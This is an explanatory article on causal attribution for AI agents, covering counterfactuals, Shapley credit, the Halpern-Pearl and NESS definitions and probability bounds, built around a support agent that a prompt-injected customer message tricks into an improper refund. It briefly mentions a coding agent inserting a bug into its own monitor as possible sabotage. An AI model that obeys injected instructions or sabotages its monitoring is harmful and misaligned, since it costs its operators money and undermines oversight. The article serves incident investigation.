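# Causal attribution for AI agents: why an agent acted and what it caused

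## The questions and the causal models used to answer them

Causal attribution for AI agents means finding out why an agent acted as it did and how much of the outcome it caused. An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment. Most of the agents relevant here are language models that use tools. They look something up, edit a file or send a payment, then read the result and choose the next action. The concepts come from philosophy, law and statistics, where people studied what makes one event the cause of another long before AI existed.

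Suppose a customer-support agent at an online shop receives a customer's message containing a hidden instruction to ignore the shop's rules and issue a full refund (an attack called prompt injection). The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and calls the refund tool. A second agent, whose job is to check refunds before they are paid, approves the refund. The order didn't qualify for one, so the shop loses money.

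*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses a single-agent version of this story to warn against blaming the step that carries out a harmful action, because the agent has usually decided on the action at an earlier step. The call to the refund tool follows mechanically from a decision one step earlier, so blaming the call doesn't help an investigator explain the refund.

The shop's engineers have a complete log of the run, meaning the whole sequence of steps from the task to the outcome. Other authors call it a trajectory or a trace. In Shah's notation a run looks like this:

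s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y

Here s₀ is the starting state, each a is an action, each o is what the tool returns, and y is a score for the outcome. Each action is sampled from the agent's policy, which assigns a probability to every possible action in every situation. The same model given the same message may grant a refund one time and refuse it the next, so the log shows one of many possible runs.

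Many models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they act. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* that this text need not reflect the computation that produced the action, so the reason it gives may not be the agent's actual reason.

### Three questions about one refund

People investigating an incident like this usually want to know why the agent acted as it did, whether it caused the loss, and how responsibility is divided among everything that contributed. These questions are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

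The first question is why the agent acted. It may have taken the hidden instruction for a genuine one from the shop, misread the order's status, or recognized the trick and gone along anyway. Each of these would leave the same tool call in the log. Okcu and colleagues separate an agent's belief about its situation, its preferences over outcomes, and the mechanism that turns the two into an action, because a fault in any of them can produce the same bad move. They describe three cases in which a language model navigating a small maze walked into a wall. When asked about the direction it had chosen, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked, so better information would not have helped it.

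The right response to an agent's action depends on why the agent acted. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent that puts a bug into the code that monitors it. This looks like sabotage, but it could also be confusion or an ordinary mistake, and a scheming model needs a very different fix from a confused one.

Whether the loss was the agent's doing is a separate matter. The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg, in Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), gives the example of a small child who puts things into the basket on a shopping trip. The child plainly means to help. To judge that, it is enough to look at what the child does. To judge whether the child did help, one has to imagine the trip without the child, and it might have gone faster. Lawyers have a version of this in the "but for" test: but for the driver's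 running the red light, the pedestrian would have been unhurt. The two judgements can come apart in either direction. A support agent that sets out to defraud the shop, and that the second agent blocks, has bad reasons and has caused no loss. An honestly fooled one may well have caused the loss. (The but-for test has a famous weakness, overdetermination, where two events are each enough for the outcome and removing either changes nothing.)

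Another question is how to divide causal responsibility for the loss. The customer wrote the message, the first agent was misled by it, and the second agent let it through. If the loss needed all three, asking which of them caused it is a poor question.

### The refund as a structural causal model

To get beyond intuition, researchers write the case down as a structural causal model: a set of variables, with an equation for each that fixes its value from other variables and from noise. The noise stands for whatever the model leaves unexplained. Five variables will do for the refund, each of them 1 for yes or 0 for no. M is whether the message carries a hidden instruction, D whether the first agent decides to refund, R whether it calls the refund tool, A whether the second agent approves, and L whether the shop loses the money. Two noise terms, U_D and U_A, are independent random numbers spread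 evenly between 0 and 1. With invented probabilities, and only for orders that do not qualify, the equations are:

- D = 1 if U_D is below 0.3 when M = 1, or below 0.03 when M = 0
- R = D
- A = 1 if R = 1 and U_A is below 0.3
- L = R × A

So the first agent falls for the trick 30% of the time and makes the same mistake without it 3% of the time. The second agent approves 30% of the bad refunds that reach it. Writing a policy as an equation with a noise term is standard practice, and *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) does this for agents in general. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses a coarser model for language-model agents that includes only the user's prompt, the agent's actions, the environment's feedback and the final report.

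With the equations in place, three kinds of query come apart.

Observing means asking which things usually occur together. Suppose one message in ten carries a hidden instruction. Among messages that lead to approved refunds, the share is about 53 percent, because tampered messages produce most of the refund calls. An analyst who sees an approval can therefore infer that the message is more likely than average to have been tampered with.

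Intervening means setting a variable from outside. A forced approval, for example, is written do(A = 1), and the analyst replaces the equation for A with "A = 1" and leaves the other equations alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, where forcing the flame to low makes the meat come out rare but doesn't move the gas knob. An intervention affects only what is downstream of it, so if the shop wired the second agent to approve everything, the share of tampered messages would stay at one in ten. Intervening on the message does change the loss. The shop loses money 9 percent of the time under do(M = 1) (0.3 × 0.3) and only 0.9 percent of the time under do(M = 0).

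Those figures describe the system in general, but the shop wants to know whether the loss from this refund would have happened if the message had been clean. That is a counterfactual question, and *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives a three-step method for answering it.

1. Infer the noise (Pearl's term is abduction). The message was tampered with and the money went, so U_D and U_A must both have been below 0.3. Nothing more is known about either.
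2. Change the variable. Replace the equation for M with M = 0.
3. Recompute. The first agent now refunds only if U_D is below 0.03, which is a tenth of the range still open. The second agent would approve again, since U_A is already known to be below 0.3.

The counterfactual gives a 10 percent chance that the shop would have lost its money even without the hidden instruction, and a 90 percent chance that it would still have it. The 10 percent is more than ten times the 0.9 percent that the intervention gave, because the counterfactual uses what happened as evidence about the noise.

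That figure depends on an assumption that we cannot test from the logs. The model uses a single random variable, U_D, for both clean and tampered messages, so any draw that leads to a refund on a clean message would also have led to one on a tampered message. Li and colleagues instead draw the action afresh from the policy at any step where the situation differs from the one that occurred, which makes the chance of a loss with a clean message 3 percent. In a third model, no draw would lead to a refund on both kinds of message, and the chance would fall to zero. All three models give the same observed frequencies and the same result for every intervention. The choice between them matters little in this case, because the probability that the hidden instruction made the difference is between 90 and 100 percent. But if the agent refunded clean messages 15 percent of the time, the range would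 be 50 to 100 percent.

For language models, the noise comes from a concrete source, the sampler, which picks each token (a word or part of one) at random according to the model's probabilities. One kind of sampler, known as Gumbel-max, adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the highest. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes reusing those random numbers when running the model again on a changed input. The method is stable, meaning that if the change raises the original token's odds relative to the others, the same token comes up again. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) adds a way to infer the random numbers from a finished text. With two options, the Gumbel-max method amounts to the single dial, so it would return the 10 percent.

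Tokens may be the wrong level to analyze, though. An agent can announce a refund in many ways, and chance in the wording differs from chance in the decision to refund. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) therefore infers the noise behind a summary of the action (such as "refunds" or "refuses"), works out what the summary would have been in the changed situation, and then turns that summary back into an action. This level seems more useful for an investigator, but it requires choosing the summary.

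### Why watching is not enough

The case for manipulating an agent's surroundings predates the wide use of language models as agents. In the DeepMind report *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) ran six small studies on agents in two-dimensional grid worlds. They treated the agents as black boxes and assumed no knowledge of how the agents were trained.

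In one study, an agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze and has to collect a reward pill at one end of the crossbar. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the ordinary mazes each floor type always appears with the pill on the same side. Agent A trained only on ordinary mazes, while Agent B trained on every combination of floor and side. Both collected the pill almost every time. The analysts then randomized the pill's location and, separately, the floor type.

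| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only: goes left when the pill is on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Analysts put the pill on the left: goes left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Analysts lay grass: goes to the side grass had signalled | 0.996 | 0.515 |

Agent A had never been after the pill in any useful sense. It followed the floor. The arithmetic behind the middle row shows how watching misleads. To predict where an agent goes when an observer *sees* the pill on the left, one averages its behaviour over the floors that come with a left-hand pill, and in the ordinary mazes that is always the same floor. To predict where it goes when someone *puts* the pill on the left, one averages over floors as they occur overall, half grass and half sand:

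P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor), summed over the two floors

An agent that follows the floor is right on one floor and wrong on the other, which gives about a half.

A second study, on memory, placed two agents in a wide corridor where a tile of grass or sand at the start indicated which way to turn at the far end. The agents could see only one tile around themselves, so the cue was out of sight by the time they had to turn. One agent had an internal memory and the other had none, yet both turned the correct way at least 97 percent of the time. The analysts suspected that the agent without memory was drifting to one side of the corridor as soon as it saw the cue and then following the wall, in effect storing the answer in its own position. To test this, they pushed both agents across to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor. The agent with memory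 walked back and still finished correctly in 99.6 percent of cases. The agent without memory finished correctly in 10.7 percent of cases with one cue and 0.4 percent with the other.

A support agent that refused every improper refund in testing may have been checking whether the order qualified, or it may have been reacting to phrasing that the test writers happened to favour. In the second case, a hidden instruction phrased differently would get past it. More tests in the same style would not distinguish between the two explanations.

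Manipulation requires somebody to think of the right thing to change, as Déletang and colleagues acknowledge. In the maze, the floor was an obvious thing to change. They suggested that the approach would carry over to language models such as GPT-3, where they expected the difficulty to be finding good hypotheses. Aditya and Gerson now edit the prompts and files of much stronger models for the same purpose. They call such edits by far their most effective way to verify a hypothesis, but still worry about how to tell exactly what a given edit has changed.

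Sometimes nobody can run the agent again. Déletang and colleagues also tried this case, with an unknown agent that they saw pick up a red reward behind one gate. They estimated a probability of 0.992 that it would have chosen red had the other gate been open. They could do this only because they assumed that the agent was one of two known types, red-loving or green-loving, and had trained an example of each for comparison. They conclude that the question has no meaningful answer without a population of similar agents.

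Attribution is harder for outside observers of language-model agents. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) studied 370,737 posts on Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents, and asked which posts the agents had come up with themselves and which their human operators had dictated. They conjecture that nobody can tell for a single post, because for anything an agent does on its own, some private instruction would have produced the same thing. They allow a partial exception for reactions to breaking news that arrive faster than a person could have typed an instruction, which are probably the agent's own. The argument assumes that the observer cannot see how the operator configured the agent. The shop can see how its agents are configured and can rerun them, so it is in a far better position than a reader of Moltbook.

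### Dividing one failure between two steps

Suppose the shop has done all this and accepts that the loss needed two wrong steps, the first agent's decision and the second agent's approval. The usual tool for splitting a joint effect is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Let v(S) be the probability of the loss when the steps in the set S stay as they actually were and every other step gets a fresh draw from its policy. With n steps, the share of step i is

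φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out step i, and |S| is the number of steps in S. The second bracket is what step i adds when it joins S. The first is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S have joined before i. A share is therefore the average of what a step adds, taken over all the orders in which the steps could join.

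With the hidden instruction kept in place, each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 on a fresh draw. The loss then has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if neither step is fixed, 0.3 if one is fixed at its actual, wrong choice, and 1 if both are. Fixing the decision first adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, and fixing it second adds 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The decision's share is the average over these two orders, 0.455, and by symmetry the approval's share is also 0.455. The two shares sum to 0.91, the full increase from 0.09 to 1. Shares always add up to the total under this rule, which is much of its appeal.

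Simpler methods fail here because the effects they assign to the two steps don't add up to the total effect of 0.91. Redrawing one step while the other stays wrong gives each step an effect of 0.7, for a sum of 1.4. Measuring each step with the other left to chance gives 0.21 each, which leaves more than half of the total unattributed. Shah tested an estimator on a simulated failure of this form, with a third step that had no influence on the outcome. The estimator returned 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps and roughly zero for the third, with a sum of 0.909.

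The shares depend on the baseline each agent is compared with. One baseline is a fresh draw from the agent's own policy; Li and colleagues also list random behaviour and a fixed reference policy. If the shop compares the first agent with a careful one that never grants an improper refund, and the second agent with its own usual behaviour, the same calculation gives the decision a share of 0.65 and the approval 0.35.

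The attributions also depend on what counts as a contributor. So far the hidden instruction has been part of the background and has received nothing. If it is added as a third contributor, with a clean message as its baseline and fresh draws again for the two agents, it gets only about 0.07, against 0.53 for the decision and 0.39 for the approval. This is surprisingly low, since the instruction multiplies the risk of a loss by ten and this loss would very probably not have happened without it. It gets so little because the message works entirely through the first agent's decision. In every order where the decision joins first, the refund is already under way and the message adds nothing.

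## When an action counts as the cause of an outcome

So far, the shop's loss has required two wrong steps, the decision and the approval. Each step therefore passes the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome would not have happened without the event. To apply the test in a structural causal model, the analyst keeps the noise at its actual values, applies do(X = x′) to set the event's variable X to some other value x′, and checks whether the loss disappears.

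The test fails when one agent can take another's place. Suppose the shop drops the approval step and runs two support agents, agent 1 and agent 2. A customer whose order doesn't qualify for a refund writes to both.

In one version of the story, an example of overdetermination, both agents send a refund request at the same instant. The payment system pays each order only once, however many requests arrive, so the shop would still have lost the money if only one agent had sent a request. Neither request is therefore a but-for cause of the loss, and by that test nobody caused it.

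In the other version, agent 1 sends its request at 10:00 and the money goes out. Agent 2 has also decided on a refund, but at 10:01 it finds the payment has already gone out and stops. Philosophers call this preemption. The but-for test again yields no cause, since agent 2 would have paid a minute later. The failure is worse here because only agent 1's request moved the money, so it is obviously the cause.

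Both scenarios are plausible. The same message may well deceive two agents that run the same language model with the same prompt, and engineers deliberately add backup agents and automatic retries.

### Holding the facts fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the best-known repair, a definition of actual causation (causation in a particular case, as opposed to a general tendency), in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) calls the three versions original, updated and modified, and describes the approach as the most influential by citations.

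The modified version keeps the but-for test but lets the analyst hold some other facts of the case fixed while running it. Let X be one variable or several, with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables (possibly empty) and an alternative setting x′ such that, with the noise as it was, the outcome disappears under do(X = x′, W = w), where w stands for the values that the variables in W actually had.
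- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, "sending the request and greeting the customer" would be a cause whenever sending the request was. AC2 is the main condition. When W is empty, it is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

For the simultaneous refunds, let F₁ and F₂ be the two requests, with L = 1 if F₁ = 1 or F₂ = 1. To test agent 1, we set F₁ to 0. The loss still occurs, whether or not we hold fixed the only other fact, F₂ = 1. So F₁ = 1 fails AC2, and by symmetry so does F₂ = 1. The pair passes because there is no loss when both are 0, and it is minimal because neither request passes alone. The cause is therefore the two requests together, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause. He remarks that the things people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes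 in this sense. The distinction separates this case from one where a loss needs both steps, in which each step is a cause by itself.

Preemption needs more variables, because the equation for L above can't express who got there first. Let F₁ and F₂ now be the agents' decisions to refund, and let P₁ and P₂ be whether each agent's own payment goes out:

- P₁ = F₁
- P₂ = 1 if F₂ = 1 and P₁ = 0
- L = 1 if P₁ = 1 or P₂ = 1

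Both agents decided to refund, so P₁ = 1, P₂ = 0 and L = 1. If we set F₁ to 0 and hold P₂ at its actual value of 0, no payment goes out and the loss disappears, so agent 1's decision is a cause. If we set F₂ to 0, agent 1's payment still goes out, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so agent 2's decision is not a cause. It isn't part of a cause either, because any larger set of variables whose change removes the loss contains F₁ or P₁, and changing either of those alone is enough to remove it.

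Agent 2 would have paid if agent 1 hadn't, but Halpern justifies holding P₂ at 0 because what matters is what happened, and agent 2 did not pay. In the textbook version of the case, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) explains it the same way: holding Billy's miss at its actual value shows that the bottle's breaking depended on Suzy's throw.

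Halpern and Pearl's 2001 and 2005 definitions of causation let the analyst set other variables to values they never had. This made the 2001 definition count some irrelevant actions as causes. Suppose one agent drafts a refund, a second agent that should send it never does, and a third issues its own refund. The 2001 definition counts the unsent draft as a cause of the loss, because the draft would have mattered if the second agent had sent it and the third had not issued a refund. The original counterexample involves a loaded gun that nobody fires. The 2005 revision added a clause to exclude such cases. The 2015 version doesn't need that clause because it holds other variables only at their actual values, and no combination of those makes the unsent draft matter.

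This definition also takes less computation to check, but Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause is still NP-complete. The number of sets W that a plain search has to go through doubles with every added variable, so a run with hundreds of steps needs a coarser model.

The definition above changes single values, but for agents it is often more natural to change a rule, such as "refund only after checking the order". Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, in *Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems*, therefore treat a change to an agent's policy as the intervention. They show that their notion of cause agrees with Halpern and Pearl's when a finite run is unrolled into a model with a separate variable for each component at each time. Intervening on policies matters in the overdetermined case. If both agents run on the same faulty prompt, neither request is a but-for cause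 of the loss, but the prompt is, because correcting it stops both requests.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Lawyers have their own fix, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright. Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, and if the set is not sufficient without the event. The outcome only has to depend on the event within that set, even if it does not depend on the event overall.

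*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) translates this into structural equations. A set of conditions is sufficient for a variable's value if that variable's own equation yields that value regardless of the other variables, and causes can form chains. In the simultaneous refunds case, agent 1's request is a cause because it is sufficient for the loss on its own and the empty set is not. The same is true of agent 2's request. In the preemption case, a chain runs from agent 1's decision through its payment to the loss, but no such chain runs from agent 2's decision to the loss.

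| Case | But-for | Modified Halpern-Pearl | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss needed both steps | each is a cause | each is a cause | each is a cause |
| Both agents refund at once | no cause | the pair is the cause, each request a part | each is a cause |
| Agent 1 refunds, agent 2 would have | no cause | agent 1 only | agent 1 only |

The NESS test's results depend on what "sufficient" means, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that the test looks formal but never defines the word. In the refund example, agent 2's decision was sufficient for the loss in a loose sense, because once agent 2 had made it, the money was going out one way or another. On that reading, NESS makes agent 2 a cause in the preemption case too. Beckers's translation avoids this by requiring sufficiency at each link in the chain, and agent 2's chain breaks at a payment that never happened.

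In a chain of actions, plain NESS can count a correct refusal as a cause of the loss. Suppose agent 1 had correctly refused the refund and agent 2 had then paid it. Agent 2's payment caused the loss, and it required that no payment had already gone out. Agent 1's refusal met that requirement, so plain NESS counts the refusal as a cause. Beckers calls such results unacceptable and adds a condition that an event is not a cause if its alternative would have led to the outcome by all or part of the same route. Refusing leads to the loss through both payment variables, and refunding would have led to it through the first alone, so the refusal is not a cause. Agent 1's refund in the original story still counts as a cause, because refusing would have needed the extra step through agent 2.

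The two traditions are closely related. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) formalizes a version of NESS that agrees with the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition on all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) compares twelve ways of defining "necessary" and "sufficient" and proves that one of them is equivalent to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. That version judges sufficiency given the actual circumstances. Agent 2's request is coming anyway, so agent 1's isn't needed, and only the two requests together count as a cause.

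### The choice of variables

All these verdicts depend on the model, and someone has to choose its variables. In the preemption case, if the log records the two decisions and the loss but not whose payment went out, we can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination, and agent 2 counts as part of a cause.

Halpern gives a stranger example, which also applies to the simultaneous refunds. An analyst could add three variables that record whether the loss came from agent 1's request only, agent 2's request only, or both. Holding "agent 2's request only" at its actual value of 0 while removing agent 1's request then makes the loss disappear. Each request is now a cause rather than part of one. If the analyst keeps only the "agent 2's request only" variable, and makes the loss depend on it and on agent 1's request, then agent 1's request is the sole cause and agent 2's isn't even part of one.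 Yet any given combination of requests leads to the same loss in all three models.

Halpern defends this as a feature, because the variables reflect what the modeler wants to know, whether that is the mechanism behind the loss or only whether the loss was due to agent 1. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, add that once the variables are chosen, there is an objectively correct set of equations, which experiments could in principle check. Both points seem right, but they help little when the variables come from a logging format that wasn't designed for assigning blame. A reasonable precaution is to describe the agents symmetrically and check whether the verdict stays the same when an intermediate step is added or removed.

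### Same equations, different intuitions

Even with the variables fixed, the equations may not be enough to determine what caused an outcome. Suppose a security agent revokes a maintenance agent's permission to delete anything. An hour later, the maintenance agent could try to delete a customer database but doesn't. The database survives if there is no attempt or if the permission is gone, and here both are true. This equation has the same form as the one for the simultaneous refunds, so any definition based only on equations must treat the two cases alike. But few people would say that revoking the permission saved the database, since nothing threatened it. (In Halpern and Hitchcock's version, an assassin decides not to poison a cup of coffee, and a bodyguard adds the antidote anyway.) The 2005 definition counts the revocation as a cause. The modified definition counts it as part of a cause,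 which is a weaker claim but still gives it the same status as the refund requests.

Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible worlds by how normal they are. They add a clause to AC2 requiring the imagined world in which the outcome disappears to be at least as normal as the actual one. A world where support agents send no improper refunds easily meets this requirement, but a world where a maintenance agent tries to wipe the database with its permission intact does not, so revoking the permission does not count as a cause. They also use the ranking to grade causes, and the best cause is the one whose removal leads to the most normal world. This would explain why people usually name one event when asked for the cause of something, even though a counterfactual definition allows many.

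"Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen, including moral rules, company policies and the proper working of a machine. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments by Knobe and Fraser in which people were more likely to call an action a cause if it broke a policy. One objection is that this makes causation depend on values and points of view. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this for actual causation, which they see as a specialized tool for assigning responsibility after the fact, and say the objective part is in the equations. They also insist that people argue for the norms they choose, as a lawyer would have to in court. For AI agents, the different kinds of norm can easily conflict. For example, if an agent wrongly issues refunds in response to 30 percent of tampered messages, those refunds are typical behavior for the agent even though each one violates the shop's policy.

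Another case is a harder test for normality. A backup agent copies a database. A migration agent, which runs only when a backup exists, then corrupts the original, and the shop restores the data from the copy. All three Halpern-Pearl definitions count the backup as a cause of the data's survival, because if the corruption is held fixed, the data survive only if there is a copy. But without the backup, the migration would not have run and the original would not have been corrupted. For a case with this structure, Halpern argues that a world in which the corruption happens without a backup contradicts the story and is too abnormal to count.

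But the preemption verdict depends on a similar world, where agent 2 decides to refund and nobody has paid yet, but its payment still doesn't go out. The 2005 definition lets an analyst suppose instead that agent 2 never decided on a refund, which is normal enough. The modified definition rules out this alternative because it allows only actual values. An analyst who wants both the modified definition and the normality clause therefore has to argue, case by case, which departures from the system's workings are tolerable.

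### The monitor that raised no alarm

Suppose the shop also runs a monitor that can stop any refund by raising an alarm, and the monitor stays silent. An alarm would have prevented the loss, so the silence is a but-for cause and therefore a cause under every definition above. That seems reasonable for the monitor, but the shop's owner could also have raised an alarm, and so could the stock-keeping agent if it had access to the payment system, which makes their silence a but-for cause too.

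Halpern and Hitchcock discuss omissions using the example of a neighbour who doesn't water a holidaymaker's flowers in hot weather, and they find four positions among philosophers. Beebee and Moore deny that omissions are causes. Lewis and Schaffer count them as causes like any other, while Dowe and Hall give them a secondary status. For McGrath, it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. A suitable ranking of worlds can reproduce any of the four positions, so the framework is flexible but doesn't settle the dispute. McGrath's view fits engineered systems best, because their designers assign jobs. For example, watching refunds was the monitor's job, not the stock-keeping agent's. The view does require that somebody wrote the jobs down before the incident.

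When safeguards fail together, the outcome is again overdetermined. Suppose an alarm stops a refund only if an employee reads it, and one day the monitor raised no alarm and no employee was on duty. Neither failure passes the but-for test, and the people responsible for either one can truthfully say that fixing it alone would not have prevented the loss. Under the modified definition, the two failures together are a cause and each is part of it, while under NESS each failure is itself a cause.

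### Agents that follow orders

For teams of AI agents, at least, the most serious objection to the modified definition is that it can fail to count an obedient agent's action as a cause. Suppose agent 1, the lead agent, sends the improper refund request and at the same moment instructs agent 2, which always complies, to send it too. Either request is enough to cause the loss. Agent 1's action is a but-for cause because without it neither request goes out. Agent 2's request is not a cause, and by AC3 it isn't part of one either, because changing agent 1's action alone prevents the loss. Rosenberg and Glymour raised this objection with the example of a gang whose members all shoot a victim on their leader's order. Under the modified definition, only the leader caused the death, which they call morally intolerable. Beckers uses the example to argue for a different definition.

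His preferred definition, one of the twelve, is a strict form of NESS. It counts an event as a cause if two conditions hold. First, the event and some other facts of the case together guarantee every step of a chain leading to the outcome, whatever values the variables outside the chain are set to. Second, some alternative to the event, combined with the same facts, does not guarantee the outcome through that chain or any part of it. Agent 2's request guarantees the loss even if the lead agent is forced to do nothing, and withholding the request does not guarantee the loss. So agent 2's request is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the lead agent's.

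Beckers also argues that the modified definition treats similar cases inconsistently. Suppose a refund goes out if one agent drafts it and another sends the draft, or if a third agent pays it directly, and all three act. Under the modified definition, the draft is part of a cause if the sender and the third agent act independently or if the third agent copies the sender, but not if the sender copies the third agent. Under Beckers's definition, the draft is a cause in all three cases because somebody sent it. The two definitions disagree on only one of the examples Halpern used, a voting rule, and Halpern himself thinks the modified definition gets that example wrong unless one adds variables.

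There is still no agreed definition of causation for these cases. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, proposes a new definition that gives almost the same verdicts as an earlier one of his but rests on different grounds. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that a universal mathematical definition has been hard to find and that some authors now argue for having several. Investigators can work without a single definition because the competing ones agree wherever the but-for test finds a cause. Where the definitions disagree, as in the case of the obedient agent, investigators should name the one they use in the incident report.

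### When chance decides

The definitions so far assume the noise is known, but in practice nobody observes it. The hidden instruction example showed that models that fit the same experiments can give different answers about a single case, and those answers can be completely opposed.

A hypothetical shipping agent chooses between carriers A and B, and half of the parcels arrive broken whichever it picks. One explanation is that half of the parcels are badly packed and would break with either carrier. Another is that half break only in the heat of A's vans and the other half only in the cold of B's. Let X = 1 if the agent chooses A and 0 if it chooses B, let Y = 1 if the parcel breaks and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be a fair coin flip with values 0 and 1. The packing model is Y = U. The temperature model is Y = U if X = 1, and Y = 1 − U if X = 0.

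If a parcel sent with A arrives broken, the agent's choice made no difference under the packing model, because the parcel would have broken anyway, but under the temperature model it would have arrived intact with the other carrier. No trial can decide between the models, because a trial sends each parcel only once and both models predict that half the parcels sent with each carrier will break. Statisticians say that the counterfactual is not identifiable.

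Rerunning an agent in a sandbox usually doesn't show what would have happened in the original run if the situation had been different, because a rerun with fresh random draws is a different case. To find out, we would need to restore the original draws and also know how they would have affected the changed situation.

What one can do is work out how far the data narrow the answer. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, do this for the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the action, given that both did happen:

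PN = P(Y = 0 under do(X = 0) | X = 1, Y = 1)

Suppose engineers switch an agent's action on and off at random and find harm in 90 percent of cases with the action and 40 percent without it. Because the switching is random, both groups have the same mix of cases. Out of 100 typical cases, let a be the number that end in harm either way, b the number harmed only with the action, and c the number harmed only without it. Then a + b = 90 and a + c = 40. The second equation means a is at most 40. It is also at least 30, because 90 and 40 add up to 130 and there are only 100 cases. So b is between 50 and 60. Of the 90 cases that end in harm with the action, between 50 and 60 would not have ended in harm without it, so the probability of necessity is between 56 and 67 percent.

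In general, with p₁ for the rate of harm with the action and p₀ for the rate without it, the bounds are

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

Tian and Pearl proved that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. The same formula gives the range of 90 to 100 percent for the hidden instruction. For the parcels it gives 0 to 100 percent, so we can learn nothing from the data about the single case.

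The formula requires that the action be random, but agents choose their actions for reasons. Suppose an agent acts in half of all cases when nobody intervenes. Harm follows in 90 percent of the cases where it acts and 20 percent of the cases where it doesn't. Based on these two rates, the formula would put the probability that the action was necessary for the harm at 78 percent or more. But suppose an experiment that blocks the action everywhere still finds harm in 40 percent of all cases. The cases where the agent wouldn't have acted anyway account for 10 of those 40 percentage points. The other 30 must come from the half where it would have acted, so 60 percent of those cases end in harm even without the action. The probability that the action was necessary is then only 33 to 44 percent, because the agent tended to act where harm was already more likely. Tian and Pearl's general bounds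 combine logs and experiments in this way, which can support conclusions that neither source supports alone. Knowing part of the system's structure can also help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds by ruling out possibilities that conflict with a partly known causal diagram.

The probability of necessity is still a but-for measure, so it too can miss a cause when another action would have produced the same outcome. It is zero for each of the two simultaneous refunds. In the preemption example, if agent 2 would have gone through with its refund only 30 percent of the time, agent 1's refund has a probability of necessity of 70 percent, although it is an actual cause under the modified definition regardless of what agent 2 would have done.

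### Assumptions that give a single answer

Getting one number from a range requires an assumption about the noise. This is usually monotonicity, which the first model of the hidden instruction already assumed: the action never prevents harm. Then c is 0, a is 40, b is 50, and the probability of necessity is 50 out of 90, or 56 percent. Li and colleagues redraw the outcome after changing the action, which gives a different number. Beckers (2024) starts from a related idea in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*. He rejects the assumption that each intervention leads to exactly one counterfactual world, and carries over from the actual world only what the equations still allow.

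| Assumption | Harm 90% with, 40% without | Harm 50% either way |
|---|---|---|
| The action never prevents harm | 56% | 0% |
| The outcome is a fresh draw | 60% | 50% |
| As few cases as possible go wrong both ways | 67% | 100% |

With more than two possible outcomes, monotonicity is no longer enough to determine what would have happened under a different action. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show the problem with four outcomes, which can stand for a support agent's options. With its usual prompt, the agent asks for a photo 25 percent of the time, refunds 25 percent, refuses 30 percent and passes the case to a human 20 percent. With a revised prompt, the figures are 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent, in the same order. If the agent gave a refund with its usual prompt, these figures and monotonicity don't determine what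 it would have done with the revised one.

One way to model the choice is to lay the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and pick a random point. A refund means the point fell between 0.25 and 0.5. That stretch belongs to "refuse" on the revised line if the options stay in the same order. If "pass to a human" comes before "refuse" on both lines, it belongs to "pass to a human" instead. The order is arbitrary and cannot be learned from any data. The answer "refuse" is also odd, because refusing has become less likely while refunding is as likely as before.

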